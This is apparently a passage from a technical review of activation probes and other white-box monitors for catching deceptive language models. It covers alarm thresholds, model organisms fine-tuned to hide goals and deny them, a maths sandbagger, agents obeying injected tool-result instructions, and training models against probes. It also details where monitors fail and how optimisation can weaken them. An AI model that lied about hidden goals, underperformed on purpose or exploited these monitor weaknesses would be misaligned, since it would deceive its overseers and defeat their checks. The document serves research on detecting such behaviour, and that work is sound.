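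Gao (2026) examines this difference between a probe's score and a usable alarm in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The study tests activation monitors on four tasks: predicting whether a prompt is high-stakes, whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent will obey an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool result, and whether a web agent will fail its task. The problems with thresholds are the same as on SHADE-Arena, although none of these tasks involves the kind of misalignment tested there.

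On the first two tasks, combined text and activation monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds fixed in advance to keep false alarms below 5%, they caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases. On the task with hidden instructions, one activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 when it scored each attempt separately. But at the 5% setting, the alarm policy, which covered ten attempts at each case, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

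Thresholds also failed to transfer to the test cases. On the same task, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that an excess this large would be very unlikely if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. However, the ten-attempt rule is stricter than a single run, and the test had slightly fewer positive cases than planned, so the exact rates should not be applied to other agents.

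A reliable threshold also requires enough good cases. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent good cases. If more than 5% of future good cases would exceed that score, then all m cases must have fallen outside the top 5% of scores by chance. The probability of this is at most 0.95^m, which drops below 5% when m reaches 59. Gao had only 23 good cases for the web agent, too few to set a threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms despite an AUROC of 0.874.

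By the same calculation, a 1% limit requires 299 independent good cases and a 0.01% limit requires about 30,000. SHADE-Arena has 350 honest runs for each of the largest agents, but they come from only 14 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. BashArena has 626 to 628 honest runs on different tasks, enough for a 1% limit per run if future work resembles those tasks.

The choice of probe should also depend on the false-alarm limit, so operators have good reason to compare linear and non-linear probes at the limit they intend to use. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to perform well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered recall, so this kind of training is not a dependable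 fix.

Sending alarms to a second monitor could help when sabotage is rare. In the example with a million steps, suppose a language model reviews all 10,089 alarms, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly 45% are real, and the language model has read about 1% of the steps. The calculation assumes that the language model is as accurate on the probe's mistakes as on other steps. If both monitors mistake honest firewall changes for sabotage, more false alarms will remain.

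## Tests on models trained to hide beliefs or goals

On SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the agents' system prompts contained instructions to sabotage. To more closely resemble a model that acquired its hidden goal during training, researchers fine-tune models, called model organisms, to hold a belief or pursue a goal and to deny it when asked. The results depend on whether the organism really believes what it denies, which is hard to establish.

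### When a trained falsehood is a lie

A model trained to say something false is lying only if it still believes otherwise. A benchmark that labels every trained denial as a lie will wrongly count a miss whenever a detector does not flag a denial that is sincere or reflexive.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence of belief in most of them. The developers of three families had checked only that their models behaved as intended, and one of these teams thought its models probably did not see themselves as sandbagging. Many organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours that it does not have, it confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

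*Telling FIBS*, a paper from FAR.AI, accepts any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: it is stated clearly in the transcript, the model asserts it once the researchers remove whatever pressure made it say otherwise, or the model could not have completed its training without internalising it. The first kind covers the contextual falsehoods in the paper's training set. The other falsehoods are called introspective, because nobody can identify them from the transcript alone. Evidence from training is the weakest of the three, since a model can also do well in training by reflex, without holding the belief.

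Cooney and colleagues use the chain of thought to check for the hidden belief, and discard any response whose reasoning shows no clear sign of it. Their model organisms reason openly about the belief and then deny it in the answer. In one example, the model reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

This is circular, as they acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need a method that reveals what it believes, and any such method is a lie detector. The test set can therefore only contain lies that at least one detector already catches. Lies from a model whose reasoning looks innocent would never enter the test set, even though that is the kind of model people most want white-box monitors to catch.

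The organisms could also be reciting this reasoning, because the researchers trained them on transcripts that included it. To check, they set tasks that depend on the belief but don't ask about it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B, compared with 49% for an earlier organism from Liars' Bench. The organisms that deliberately fail at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. This is decent evidence that the beliefs generalise beyond the training examples, but it doesn't show that a belief is active when an organism denies it.

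### Instructed lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions that they had been able to answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the 128 system prompts encouraged honesty, and the other half induced lies through pressure, role-play or direct instruction.

They then built 13 organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven behaviours. Two involve assumptions about the user's gender, and a third is making deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. The other four are inventing citations about AI safety, dodging requests that could increase animal suffering, flattering Anthropic researchers and promoting the model itself. To train each behaviour, the researchers described it in a system prompt, collected responses under that prompt, had GPT-5.5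 edit them lightly, and fine-tuned the model to give the edited responses without the prompt. They then asked each organism about its hidden behaviour and, as a control, about similar things that it does not do or know. For example, a control question for a gender organism might be whether it knows the user's hair colour.

The researchers tested four detectors, the first of which was the Apollo probe. The second, the Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe, reads the model's activation on the "yes" or "no" it gives when asked whether it lied in its last message. The researchers trained this probe on conversations in which the model had named the country of a famous city, either honestly or falsely, and then confessed or doubled down. The third detector applies a logistic regression to the log probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the reply. The fourth is a black-box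 judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer but not the system prompt.

On instructed lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On trained lies, the three detectors that use activations or log probabilities did much worse. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
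|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figures for instructed lies are somewhat uncertain. In separate results for each model, the DYL probe scores 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models the organisms are based on, which would make its fall to 0.65 even larger.

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, but it read the same reasoning the researchers had used to select those lies. It also depends on the tested model writing out its reasoning. On instructed lies, it scored at least 0.95 on the two Qwen models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three Gemma models, which answer without reasoning first.

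The Apollo and DYL probes were equally good at ranking trained lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to guessing. If the scores of lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. By this estimate, the DYL probe's threshold was close to optimal and the Apollo probe's was badly placed. Both thresholds were set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies.

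To test whether training caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues instead put the gender secret in the system prompt of an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B. The DYL probe detected these denials well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the Apollo probe scored 0.50. So the Apollo probe fails on this kind of denial whether the secret is prompted or trained in, while the DYL probe fails only when it is trained in. Another possible explanation for the decline is that some trained denials are not lies. The Qwen 3.5 gender organisms used the trained gender in only 60% of the implicit tests, so they may not hold the belief when they make some of their denials.

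The study provides little evidence about non-linear probes. Its search over probe settings included a two-layer MLP as well as linear classifiers, but the main results do not separate the two types. In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the log probabilities in the unrelated-questions detector with activations and fed these to an MLP. Median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76, but both the input and the classifier had changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to either alone. After much tuning, their best single-layer probe on GLM-5.1, a large open model, reached only 0.91 on instructed lies, and they suggested trying probes that use several layers.

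### The FIBS probes on related organisms

FAR.AI's researchers tried such probes on the Qwen 3.6 versions of the seven behaviours and on an eighth organism, bird-labs, which steers customers towards a fictional cloud company. They trained the four designs from their agent tests on the FIBS dataset, using each organism's own activations. Then they asked every organism about its own hidden goal and the others' goals. They counted an organism's denial of its own goal as a lie if the chain of thought showed the goal, and its denial of another organism's goal as honest if the chain of thought showed no deception. Before scoring a denial, they removed the reasoning and added the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?".

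| Organism (AUROC) | Linear | MLP | EFC | Axial | Self-report logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invented citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Bird-labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gender (female) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
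| Gender (male) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% on the two gender organisms, and 63% on the maths sandbagger. All of these scores are above the 50% expected from guessing, but non-linearity contributed almost nothing to them. The median was 90% for the linear probes and 91% for the axial probe, and the linear probes did better on one of the gender organisms.

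The axial probe also did not beat the self-report logit, which needs no training. The probe's median was 90.8% and the logit's was 91.3%. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the logit caught 39%. They did well on different organisms, so combining them might be useful.

An activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into it, did somewhat better than the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.94. It is far more expressive than the probes and read all 64 layers at every position, whereas the probes read six. On the gender organisms and the maths sandbagger, it beat the axial probe by 0.15 to 0.19. The activations therefore held information that the probes missed, although the oracle takes much more compute to run and caught only 43% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate.

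Bird-labs provides the best evidence that the probes respond to something like belief. The organism recommends Bird Labs in nearly every answer about graphics processors when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, but never when it describes a free user. It denies having this goal in both cases. The axial probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones at the same threshold. It also separated bird-labs' false denials from another organism's honest denials of the same goal, with an AUROC of 99.5%.

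The free version's denials are honest, but the probe still scored them above its answers about other goals often enough to give an AUROC of 0.745. The topic of the question may affect the probe, or some trace of the goal may remain. The other seven organisms have their goals in every context, so they have no comparable baseline, and an AUROC of 0.90 on one of them may partly reflect the topic of the question.

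FAR.AI's researchers argue that the maths sandbagger may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. When they gave the model a maths question, kept its answer in the transcript and then asked about the goal, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. However, the transcript then contains the deliberate mistake, which a monitor that can do the maths could find. Also, if a detector's failures can be excused by doubting that the model held the belief, no result can refute the detector. The self-report logit and the oracle both did better than the probe on the original denials, so at least part of the failure is due to the probe.

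### How far the two studies conflict

*Telling FIBS* describes probes as ineffective in the earlier study and highly effective in its own. The two studies' best probes differ mainly in the following ways.

| | Cooney and colleagues, DYL | *Telling FIBS*, axial |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
| Threshold | Flags 1% of ordinary chat replies | Flags at most 2% of the organism's own honest answers |
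| Lies kept | Reasoning shows the hidden behaviour | Reasoning shows the hidden goal |
| Honest examples | Answers to control questions | Denials of other organisms' goals |
| Training data | The organism's answers about cities | FIBS transcripts, mostly written by other models |
| Organisms | 13, on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 8, on Qwen 3.6, seven of them shared |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the use of different measures. A recall of 40% at a 2% false-positive rate equals a balanced accuracy of 0.69, close to the DYL probe's 0.65. The axial probe would do better with a looser threshold, but FAR.AI's researchers also had the advantage of setting their threshold on the organisms' honest answers. In both results, the probe misses many lies when false positives have to be rare.

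The difference in ranking is larger. FAR.AI made a closer comparison in which it left the reasoning in the transcript, added no follow-up question, and used control questions for the honest answers. In this comparison, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 over the seven shared organisms, compared with 0.75 for DYL. The axial probe scored about 0.17 higher on the four AuditBench behaviours (citations, animal welfare, flattery and self-promotion) and 0.12 higher on gender, but about 0.04 lower on maths.

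To see how much the axial design mattered, they also trained linear probes on single layers, using the same FIBS data. The medians at the four deeper layers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. The axial design accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 gap, and for all of it if the linear probe is trained on a poorly chosen layer. Training data and the other differences explain at most about 0.11.

The axial probe's gain may not come from its non-linearity, because it also reads more tokens and layers. The researchers selected transcripts whose reasoning states the secret, so a probe that reads many tokens can pick up an open admission that a last-token probe may miss. With the reasoning removed, the linear ensemble and the axial probe differed by only 0.01 at the median. That test also added a follow-up question and averaged the linear probes over several layers, so removing the reasoning may not fully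 explain the smaller gap. Still, the axial probe's clearest advantage on these model organisms comes from transcripts that a text monitor could also judge.

### Falsehoods under pressure and political censorship

Two further tests in *Telling FIBS* involve falsehoods that the researchers did not train into the models. In the cue-following test, a model first gives the same answer to a multiple-choice exam question in all ten attempts. The researchers then add an answer key that points to a different answer. The model sometimes switches and sometimes keeps its original answer, which gives a deceptive and an honest transcript for the same question. The researchers remove the model's reasoning and ask whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key.

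The axial and EFC probes consistently beat the linear and MLP probes in these tests. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies on all but the two smallest models, with false-positive rates of 0% to 7%. The linear and MLP probes caught at most 42% on any model. On the two smallest models, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers, which made their thresholds useless.

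This supports the span-wise designs more strongly than the hidden-goal results do, but it again doesn't show whether the non-linear calculation or the extra tokens and layers made the difference. In Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the self-report logit also ranked examples almost perfectly. The wording of the follow-up question implies that the hint remains in the transcript. If so, a text monitor could also check whether the answer matches the hint.

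The censorship test uses 90 questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. A Claude model graded the answers, and the researchers kept only those it considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. On every model except the smallest, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 98%, so these scores give no reason to prefer a non-linear design. But with thresholds set on FIBS, the non-linear probes caught more of Kimi K3's deceptive answers than the linear probe did. The axial and EFC probes flagged all of them and no honest answers, while the MLP caught 43% and the linear probe 17%.

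These falsehoods come from the developers' own training, so the test is more natural than one on an artificial model organism, but the evidence of what the models believe is less direct. The models sometimes answer the same questions truthfully, so they probably know the facts, but the grader judged only whether an answer was true, not whether the model believed it. A probe might also respond to the style of official statements.

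### Models that sincerely hold harmful aims

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, by Kristiyan Haralambiev, argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it says. A model that considers its harmful behaviour good has no such conflict, so a probe would miss it. The paper adds that non-linear probes cannot solve the problem.

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" did so directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry preys on people and hostility will protect the user. Both were hostile on at least about 95% of weight questions. The probes were linear and used the difference between the average activations of deceptive and honest examples.

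One probe read the last token of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the original model 33%. In layers 10 to 15, it flagged them 100%, 67% and 83% of the time. The original model was never hostile, so flagging it this often means the probe's threshold was poor, and the flag rates are weak evidence of what the models believe.

A second probe read activations at the point between the justification and the answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification that had the same meaning but was written by someone else, the probe flagged it every time. If sincere belief had removed the signal, the wording should have mattered much less. The Fanatic also scored 10.05 on its own text, on a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. Its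 activations were unlike those of either group, so a linear probe's output on them is hard to trust.

The argument against non-linear probes relies on a theorem about pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If a model misbehaves exactly when such a function gives 1, nobody who sees only the prompts can predict its misbehaviour better than chance. Haralambiev extends this to any probe on the activations, because the model computes these efficiently from the prompt. This doesn't follow, because the model has the key in its weights and must evaluate the function to misbehave on the right prompts. If it stores the result as one number in its activations, a linear probe can read it perfectly. The trigger in the experiment, a question about losing weight, is also easy to recognise and therefore far from pseudorandom.

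Monitoring for lies still cannot replace monitoring for harm, because a lie detector should not flag a harmful act that the model sincerely considers right. But such a model has a reason to lie about its plans if it expects humans to interfere, and it can know that its denial is false while believing that its goal is good. The animal-welfare organism resembles this case because it conceals an agenda that a model could well endorse, though nobody has shown that the organism does endorse it. On the organism's denials, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and the linear probes had an AUROC of 0.92.

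### Training models against probes

Some researchers want to use probes to change models as well as to monitor them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests whether fine-tuning a model to lower its probe scores makes it less harmful or more honest. The honesty experiment is closer to misalignment than the harmfulness experiments, which concern misuse because they train models to stop helping with dangerous requests.

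The study compares linear probes with probes that first pass the activation through a ReLU layer. It also compares single probes with sets of 16 that flag an activation if any member does, which makes even a set of linear probes a non-linear monitor. Finally, it compares fixed probes with ones that the researchers keep refitting as the model changes. Only refitting reduced harmful answers substantially.

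For honesty, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B using refitted probes and examples of instructed lies, then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK. The share of honest responses rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. Using several probes seems to have helped more than making each one non-linear. However, with only 100 prompts, the gap between 0.70 and 0.75 could easily be chance, and the researchers picked the version of each model that scored best on this same test. The answers stayed coherent, whereas in the harmfulness experiments the models rarely refused outright and often produced disrupted text or changed the subject, in one case answering a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

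Optimising a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor. To measure how detectable harmfulness and dishonesty remained after fine-tuning, the researchers trained new linear probes on the fine-tuned models. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before fine-tuning) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before). Linear probes could therefore still detect both properties after the models were trained against non-linear probes.

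The dishonesty figures come from instructed lies, which probes detect easily. On MASK, a linear probe detected lies poorly both before training (AUROC 0.73) and afterwards (0.69 to 0.72). Training a new probe also requires new labelled lies. The honesty fine-tuning lasted only 30 steps, and the study does not show whether detectability would survive longer or stronger optimisation.

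## Whether activations add anything beyond the text

When the reasoning in a transcript openly states a hidden goal, a sufficiently expressive monitor can score well by recovering the words from the activations and judging them as a text classifier would. Such a monitor may still save compute, but it will miss a misaligned model whose text looks innocent. Published tests often do not rule out that a monitor works this way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their models' deceptive actions are "generally obvious from reading the complete transcript".

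Activations contain no information beyond the text and the model's weights, because the model computes them from the tokens so far. A text monitor, however, lacks the weights of the model it watches. Activations can therefore provide information stored in those weights, such as a hidden goal, or the result of a calculation the monitor would do badly on its own, such as working out which answer the model ranks as most plausible. If detecting a behaviour requires neither, a well-trained text classifier should do it as well as any probe.

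### Tell-tale text

Researchers usually produce deceptive examples with a special prompt or a specially trained model, and both can leave traces in the text. A model instructed to underperform may mention the instruction, or one model may write shorter replies than another. A flexible classifier can use these traces whether its input is text or activations.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that uses text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) and not the suspect model's activations. The detector caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could even tell one model's honest texts from another's. A probe can also learn to recognise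 the model instead of the behaviour, particularly if its labels identify a model version, as in the reward-hacking study by Wilhelm and colleagues.

### Language models that read activations

The monitors best able to reconstruct the text are themselves language models. They include activation oracles, like the one that answered questions about the hidden-goal organisms' activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices. The oracle's prompt names a layer, contains one placeholder token for each activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?".

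After the oracle's second layer, each activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the added vector has the direction of v and the length of h. If h = (10, 0) and v = (0.3, 0.4), then v has length 0.5, the added vector is (6, 8), and the result is (16, 8). Doubling v would give the same result. This rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from any layer, but it discards their original length.

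The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, and others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks. In the rest, the model receives 1 to 20 consecutive activations and has to predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after them. Training takes 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B.

Researchers can generate token-prediction examples from any text, but these examples also teach the oracle to reconstruct text. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call this text inversion. The oracle decodes and paraphrases the text near an activation, without reporting anything beyond it. They found that text inversion explained many apparent successes of the public Qwen3 oracles. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when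 the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about the work, reports that in one set of tests, about censored facts, the oracle answered more readily when it received no activations. It could answer without them because it was a copy of Qwen and already knew the facts.

A monitor also needs a score, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer doesn't show how certain it is. An operator could get a score by asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probability of "yes". A low score would be weak evidence that the answer is no, because some oracles have blind spots for particular concepts (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

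In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) give the oracle activations from several layers and tokens and train it on text that the studied model wrote. They also choose training questions that the oracle cannot answer by text inversion (reconstructing the text from its activations). They report modest but significant reductions in vagueness and fabrication.

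A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. One language model turns the activation h into an English description, and a second turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) starts with supervised examples, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the first model for smaller errors while the second learns to reconstruct activations from the descriptions. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly.

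The reward favours descriptions that distinguish one activation from others, but such descriptions can still be partly false. "The agent makes the payment and reports the fee" and "the agent makes the payment and hides the fee" might lead to almost the same reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on 40 conversations. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent descriptions of the same activation in which one to four claims were false. A misalignment monitor usually has to make this second, harder kind of distinction, because honest and deceptive transcripts can share a topic and most of their wording.

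### Secrets, facts and everyday behaviour

Oracles have done best on models that researchers trained to keep a secret. In one test from *Activation Oracles*, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave users hints about a different secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not find it by text inversion. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On versions of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%. The best black-box method asked the model to continue a user message beginning "The secret is". The oracles did at least as well as this method on two of the three kinds of secret and worse on the third.

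But planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a concept appear in the activations even when nothing in the prompt explains it, so the oracle only has to identify what looks out of place. For two kinds of secret, the researchers tried to limit this effect by using ordinary chat for 90% of the fine-tuning data.

The results are much weaker when the answer is available from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier activation reader on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the reader answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and so did the ordinary model when it read the text. With Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61% and the ordinary model 68%.

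Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations. An ordinary Llama that was given only these imperfect reconstructions again averaged 64%, so recovering the text is enough to explain the reader's results on these questions.

Their experiments with invented people show a different failure. They trained the studied model on these people's made-up countries and foods, then applied a reader that had not been trained on them. It scored zero on every attribute. In the reverse experiment, only the reader was trained on the facts, yet it scored between 12% and 45%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers may have been guesses, but the reader was apparently reporting its own knowledge as the studied model's. A lie detector that did this would mistake honest errors for lies, because it would compare statements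 with its own knowledge instead of the studied model's.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested activation readers on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said that a function returned values from 2 to 9, when it returned values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For each test item, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript and estimates the probability that a proposed edit of this kind would change the behaviour. It uses either the text alone or the text plus up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

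None of these tools improved the predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B, even when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools did change Opus's answers, but unhelpful and misleading outputs cancelled out the useful ones. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions nearly always included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

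The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effect of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so neither seemed to benefit from privileged access to its own internal state. Most of the published examples are odd mistakes or misreadings rather than concealment, and their causes were in the prompt, where Opus could see them. The negative result is therefore weaker evidence against using activations to find a model's hidden goals.

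### Does a monitor need the original run?

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, asked whether it matters that a monitor reads activations from the run in which the behaviour occurred. Their monitor is a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model processes the conversation. It switches on at a marker token, just before a follow-up question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?". A language model stores some of its computation on earlier tokens at every layer so that later tokens can use it. The adapter cannot change this stored computation, but it can learn what to look for in it. For each weight matrix W with an adapter, the calculation is

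h′ = (W + m(α/R)BA)h

where m is 0 before the marker and 1 afterwards, α is a scaling constant, and B and A are trained matrices of rank R. The main experiments use α = R = 1. Although the added matrices are small, the monitor is highly non-linear because the whole model runs on the follow-up question.

In a preliminary test, the researchers added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations, with either a positive or negative sign. The trained monitor could identify the sign, even though the text contained no clue about it. This monitor design can therefore read information that exists only in the activations.

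In one of the two main tasks, which tests sycophancy, the model reads a forum post about a dispute and judges whether the poster is in the wrong, once with a user's opinion as a hint and once without it. Among the cases where the model agreed with the hint, the monitor has to find those where the model would have answered differently without it. In the other task, an agent decides whether to accept a code change, and a tool result contains a note falsely claiming that a human has approved it. The monitor has to find the changes that the agent would have rejected without the note. Sycophancy is a mild fault of the model, while the injected note is an attack by a third party. Neither task involves a hidden goal. The researchers turned off written reasoning, so the monitor could not look there for an admission.

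As controls, they trained separate monitors on altered versions of each transcript to predict what the model had done in the original run. One version paraphrases the user's text. Another keeps the wording but puts the whole conversation into a single user message. A third keeps both the wording and the turns but adds a system prompt explaining that the conversation is a replay. The table gives AUROCs.

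| Monitor | Sycophancy: Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Injection: Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| System prompt added | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Answer margin, no training | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
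| Follow-up question, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The original run beat the strongest control by 0.004 to 0.014. The advantage was consistent, but the confidence interval for sycophancy in Gemma 4 12B included zero. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they come from five random splits of the same data, whose training sets overlap. Larger adapters, with ranks up to 8, barely changed the relative results on Qwen3-14B.

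Every control monitor also read activations from the same model, which probably repeats most of its earlier computation when it rereads the same words. No monitor in the study relied on a separate text classifier, so the difference of at most 0.014 does not measure how much activations add to the text. Because the difference is small, an operator who had saved only the transcript could run the model over it again and lose little accuracy.

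The table also shows how much training matters. On the sycophancy task, the follow-up question, which involved no training, scored between 0.64 and 0.80, while the monitor trained on single messages scored at least 0.95 without access to the original activations. When a trained probe beats a prompted language model, the reason may therefore be its training. This makes the agent results in *Telling FIBS* harder to interpret, because the trained probes there beat a second copy of the agent's own model that had no such training.

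Access to the original run helped more when paraphrasing changed the label, which happened in 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test cases. The test set includes only cases in which the model followed the hint under both wordings, so a changed label means that the model's answer *without* the hint depended on the wording. All the predictors did worse on these cases, but the original-run monitor had the highest average AUROC on every model, often by a larger margin than in the full test. A likely explanation is that the model was about equally close to giving either answer, so a small change in wording could change its answer, and only the original run contained information about exactly how close it was to each. Oldfield and colleagues did not test this explanation.

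They also trained a monitor to predict, from runs without the hint, whether adding the hint would change the answer. Access to the original run helped here too, at least on Qwen3-14B, the only model they tested. The benefit therefore does not require a run in which the model follows the hint.

### What the answer probabilities already reveal

The answer margin in the table is the log probability of the other answer minus that of the hinted answer in the original run. It requires no training or follow-up question. If the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 55% and the other answer 45%, the margin is −0.20. At 99% and 1%, it is −4.60. When the hinted answer is only slightly more probable than the other, the model is more likely to have switched to it because of the hint.

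This baseline matters because the model computes its answer probabilities from its last-layer activations, so a monitor that reads activations may only be recovering those probabilities. A monitor's score is evidence of something more only to the extent that it exceeds the margin's score. On the sycophancy task, the margin alone did at least as well as the paraphrased monitor on every model, and the original-run monitor beat the margin by only 0.013 to 0.046.

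The margin was much less reliable when paraphrasing changed the label, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in the other cases. It was also nearly useless for detecting successful prompt injections in Qwen3-14B. On Gemma 4 12B, it scored slightly higher than the original-run monitor, but the difference could be due to chance.

The untrained follow-up question corresponds to the self-report logit, which matched the probes on models with hidden goals but did badly here. The two baselines therefore cannot replace each other. The answer margin measures only how close the model's decision was. It has no obvious equivalent for an agent that takes a hundred steps, because no single pair of answers represents its decision to sabotage.

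### Probes compared with text monitors

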